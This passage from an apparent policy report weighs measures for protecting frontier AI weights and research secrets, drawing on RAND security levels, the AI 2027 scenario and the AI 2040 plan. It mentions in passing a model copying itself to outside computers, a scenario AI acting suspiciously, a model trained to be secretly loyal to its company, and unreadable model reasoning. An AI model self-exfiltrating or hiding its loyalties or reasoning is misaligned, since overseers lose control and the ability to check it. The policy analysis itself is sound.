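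Aschenbrenner is more optimistic about secrecy. He thinks only a few dozen people at a company need the details of a given breakthrough, and he points to trading firms that keep their secrets even though their staff could ruin them with an hour's conversation. The comparison is limited because we hear about the firms that kept their secrets and survived, and because those firms usually face competitors rather than intelligence agencies. Trading firms also often make departing staff wait months before joining a competitor, while California, home to most of the leading AI companies, generally refuses to enforce such agreements.

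In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain solves the problem by cutting the number of people with access to its best secrets. After the theft it fires some and restricts others, which reduces the number from 2,000 to 200, and then to about 100 by the end of 2027. Even one spy among the 200 would make the top level of secrecy almost impossible. Dean expects the cut to 100 to remove that spy, after which AI systems would do most of the surveillance. OpenBrain can work with so few people in the story because AIs do most of the research. A company that still depended on its researchers would lose much more by shutting out 19 of every 20.

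### How long would it take, and who requires it?

RAND thinks most companies handling sensitive AI techniques could put ISL1 and ISL2 in place quickly, and that security-conscious defence contractors already work at a level comparable to ISL3. ISL4 and ISL5 need special buildings, trusted suppliers and a way of vetting staff, and some of this could take years. The 2024 study expected that SL5 would also require help from the national security agencies. RAND describes the burden mainly as lost speed and freedom, so a government can't use its levels to work out a budget.

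The year Dean gives for moving from WSL3 to WSL5 is compatible with the six months that Thiergart and colleagues hope for if the slow preparations come first. Without those preparations, a year looks optimistic, since constructing the buildings alone could take longer.

RAND usually advises finishing one security level before spending heavily on the next, but if a company expects to need several levels within a few years, it recommends starting the slow parts of the higher levels in parallel. This partly answers doubts about whether a state will try to steal a frontier model. A government doesn't need to be sure of the theft before approving a secure building, because waiting for certainty would leave too little time to build one. But it should be more reluctant to restrict where researchers travel or whom they talk to, since it can introduce those rules faster and they burden researchers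 every day.

So far companies and governments have asked for much less. When RAND wrote its 2024 study, several companies had promised to match their security to the dangers of their models but hadn't defined the measures in detail. In May 2025 Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights and required two people to approve access to the weights. It designed these measures mainly to stop non-state attackers.

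The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the equipment they run on. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. The code lets each company state which attackers it intends to withstand, but these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. It also exempts any model that is less capable than one anybody can download. Open models are only about four months behind closed ones, so the code could stop requiring protection for a closed model a few months after its release. This is consistent with RAND's view that there is no point in guarding copies of a public model, but it makes the rule depend on what Chinese companies decide to publish.

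A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to explain publicly how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. They must also report serious safety incidents, but theft of the weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a quiet theft like that of Agent-2 wouldn't qualify. Ro Khanna asks about such thefts in his letters, but the companies don't have to answer a letter from a member of Congress.

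### Which measures work against which routes?

The table gives rough judgements of how much each measure would slow the spread of capability by each route. "Own training" means independent replication.

| Measure | Weight theft | Leaked secrets | Distillation | Open release | Own training | Self-exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated weights and upload limits | Strong | Little | None | None | None | Strong |
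| Vetted staff and fewer people with access | Some | Some | None | None | None | Little |
| Compartments and secure offices | Little | Some | None | None | None | Little |
| Identity checks and limits on customer accounts | None | None | Some | None | None | None |
| Keeping the best model off the market | Some | None | Strong | None | None | Little |
| Legal limits on publishing weights | None | None | Little | Strong, but only where the law applies | None | None |
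| Export controls on chips | Some | Some | Some | Little | Strong | Little |

RAND's SL3 includes a limit on how many requests one customer can make, to hinder distillation, but resellers with thousands of accounts can get around it. Open release bypasses security altogether, and a company can't stop a rival from buying chips and training a model. Export controls slow replication and reduce what a thief gains.

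If weight theft were the main route, a policymaker would start with isolated storage, upload limits and the buildings needed for SL5. The government would also want to learn of any theft quickly, because otherwise it would misjudge its country's lead. If China mostly relied on leaked secrets, the money would go to vetting staff, limiting each employee's access to information and managing departures, and a company would have to choose the few ideas worth protecting this way.

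Defending against distillation involves different people than defending against weight theft. The customer department can check who is buying, companies can warn one another about suspicious accounts, and governments can impose sanctions. The strongest measure is to delay selling the best model, but that also keeps it from honest customers.

A government can respond to open release by setting tests that a model must pass before anyone publishes it. These tests won't bind a publisher in another country, so most effort would have to go into defences that work when everyone has the model. Drawing on its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* also concludes that societies need robust defences against the misuse of open models, though it argues that these models support innovation and prevent power from becoming too concentrated. If rivals mainly trained their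 own models, company security would matter much less than chips and diplomacy.

Some measures are worth having however dangerous models mainly spread. If software companies repair flaws faster and governments get better at detecting and containing new diseases, a dangerous model will do less harm wherever it came from. Basic security is cheap and also keeps out criminals. Isolating the weights is much more expensive, but it also protects against sabotage and a model copying itself to outside computers, so it would have some value even if China never tried to steal a model. Strict secrecy about methods is harder to justify on these grounds because nearly all its benefit depends on the rival lacking the same ideas.

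A policymaker who looked only at how capability has spread so far would prioritize chips and customer checks. Weight security is better understood as insurance against a theft that hasn't visibly happened yet but would do far more damage once models can speed up AI research. The theft plot helps explain why weight security is worth funding, but not how much to spend on it compared with guarding against the other routes.

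### What would a lockdown cost?

Aschenbrenner's main reply to the worry that security would slow research is that America would rather keep 90% of its speed than let a rival steal everything. He thinks companies won't accept a 10% slowdown alone because they would fall behind their competitors, but that the country gains if they all accept it. This is a good reason for a rule that binds every company. However, the 10% is his illustration, and nobody has measured how much ISL4 or ISL5 would slow research.

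The argument also depends on how fast the rival can move without stealing. Suppose a company would make 12 months of progress in a year without strict security and 10.8 months with it. If its rival would make only six months of progress by itself, strict security adds almost five months a year to the company's lead. If the rival would make 11 months by training its own models and distilling others, strict security leaves the company slightly worse off than if the rival had stolen everything and kept level. Aschenbrenner forecasts a lead of several years, which would put the rival near the first case. The four-month lag of open models shows that Chinese companies are keeping up, but not how much of their speed comes from leaked secrets.

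He also argues that the government will eventually demand a crackdown, and that companies will suffer less if they tighten security gradually. The long lead times RAND describes support this approach for buildings and suppliers, but they give less support to early restrictions on people, who may leave for another company if the rules become too unpleasant.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a model is safe. Planned Obsolescence gives an example from METR, where its author works. METR spent months preparing a report on the risk of losing control of AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It had to show in advance that each question was closely related to that risk, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The companies could also remove information from what METR published. For months only a small group inside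 METR could discuss everything METR had learned. When the author's team talked to more people, those people raised many considerations the group had missed.

In a separate exercise, only one METR employee was allowed to know how the testing was going, and he had to hide it from his manager for three weeks. A friend of the author compared METR's work to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door. The AI companies are still far from the highest security levels. If they reached those levels, with research in sealed rooms and every publication under review, outside checking could become much worse unless the inspectors had clearances and worked inside.

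Bringing inspectors inside would help, but the company or government with something to hide would still decide who may inspect. OpenBrain pushes out staff who sympathise with AI safety, the people most likely to object when Agent-4 begins to behave suspiciously. Secrecy doesn't require this, since RAND includes protection for whistleblowers at ISL2. But a whistleblower who can report only to officials is in trouble if those officials want to win the race.

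Power also becomes more concentrated when only about 100 people understand the best models, as Dean expects by the end of 2027. The METR author worries that a company could sell governments or armies a model it had trained to be secretly loyal to itself. Aschenbrenner's government-run security would move some of this power from companies to officials, but the public would be no more able to check either of them. He would reply that losing the race to China is worse, which is a judgement about politics as much as security.

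### What does the team behind AI 2027 recommend?

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (Turner and Kokotajlo, 2025), two members of the team promised a set of recommendations as their next project. They also proposed testing any policy by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The government's response to the theft in AI 2027 does badly on this test because, although security improves and China gets no more weights, AI still kills nearly everyone in one of the two endings.

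The AI Futures Project published the recommendations in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, its plan for shared research under a deal with China. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow the research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement, keeps one part of the policy that the theft plot suggests. It calls for weights to be safe from nation-states, because stolen weights would help secret projects and make misuse easier. Research data centres could send out only about a megabyte a second in total. But the research would be public, and anyone could buy computing time and test the latest models.

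The team compares this with two ways of keeping methods secret. In one, researchers work inside a secure area with American and Chinese auditors but can go home. In the other, researchers and auditors live on site and can't leave or send messages. The team gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak, and says its members aren't security experts. The last column below is calculated from those estimates. It assumes that full secrecy would give the leader a tenfold advantage in compute and that leaks reduce this advantage proportionally on a logarithmic scale, so leaking half the progress would leave about a threefold advantage.

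| Arrangement | Progress that leaks | Advantage left out of tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all research is public | About 67% | About 2 times |
| Researchers work in a secure area but go home | About 47% | About 3.4 times |
| Researchers stay inside | About 14% | About 7 times |

On these figures, letting researchers go home removes much of the benefit of a secure building. Keeping a real advantage requires isolating the researchers, and the team considers even that only a possible way to reach SL5 for secrets. Its fourth option is a ban on AI research that needs a lot of compute, which would leave few new secrets to steal.

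The team prefers openness mainly because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. If companies keep their methods to themselves, the government has to rely on experts whose employers it is trying to regulate. Publishing the research would let other scientists find mistakes. It would also weaken companies' reason to race. In the team's example, a company might develop a model that reasons in a form people can't read because it fears that a competitor will do so first. If all research were public, the company would know whether a competitor was trying, and it couldn't keep any advantage to itself.

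Distillation would still be possible under this plan because customers would keep access to frontier models, but a company would have less reason to copy a competitor's answers if it could read the competitor's methods. The case for openness is much weaker without a deal, because one country or company cannot safely follow the plan alone. If America published its methods and China did not, China would get most of the benefits its spies provide in the theft plot without having to spy.

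A commenter on the announcement objected that open research might help somebody discover a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter proposed limiting advanced methods to researchers with security clearances, making it a crime to spread them, and placing American and Chinese researchers in each other's laboratories. Someone on the team's side replied that this would have some benefits, but that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that placing inspectors in each other's laboratories would give both governments the dangerous method, which either could then use in secret.
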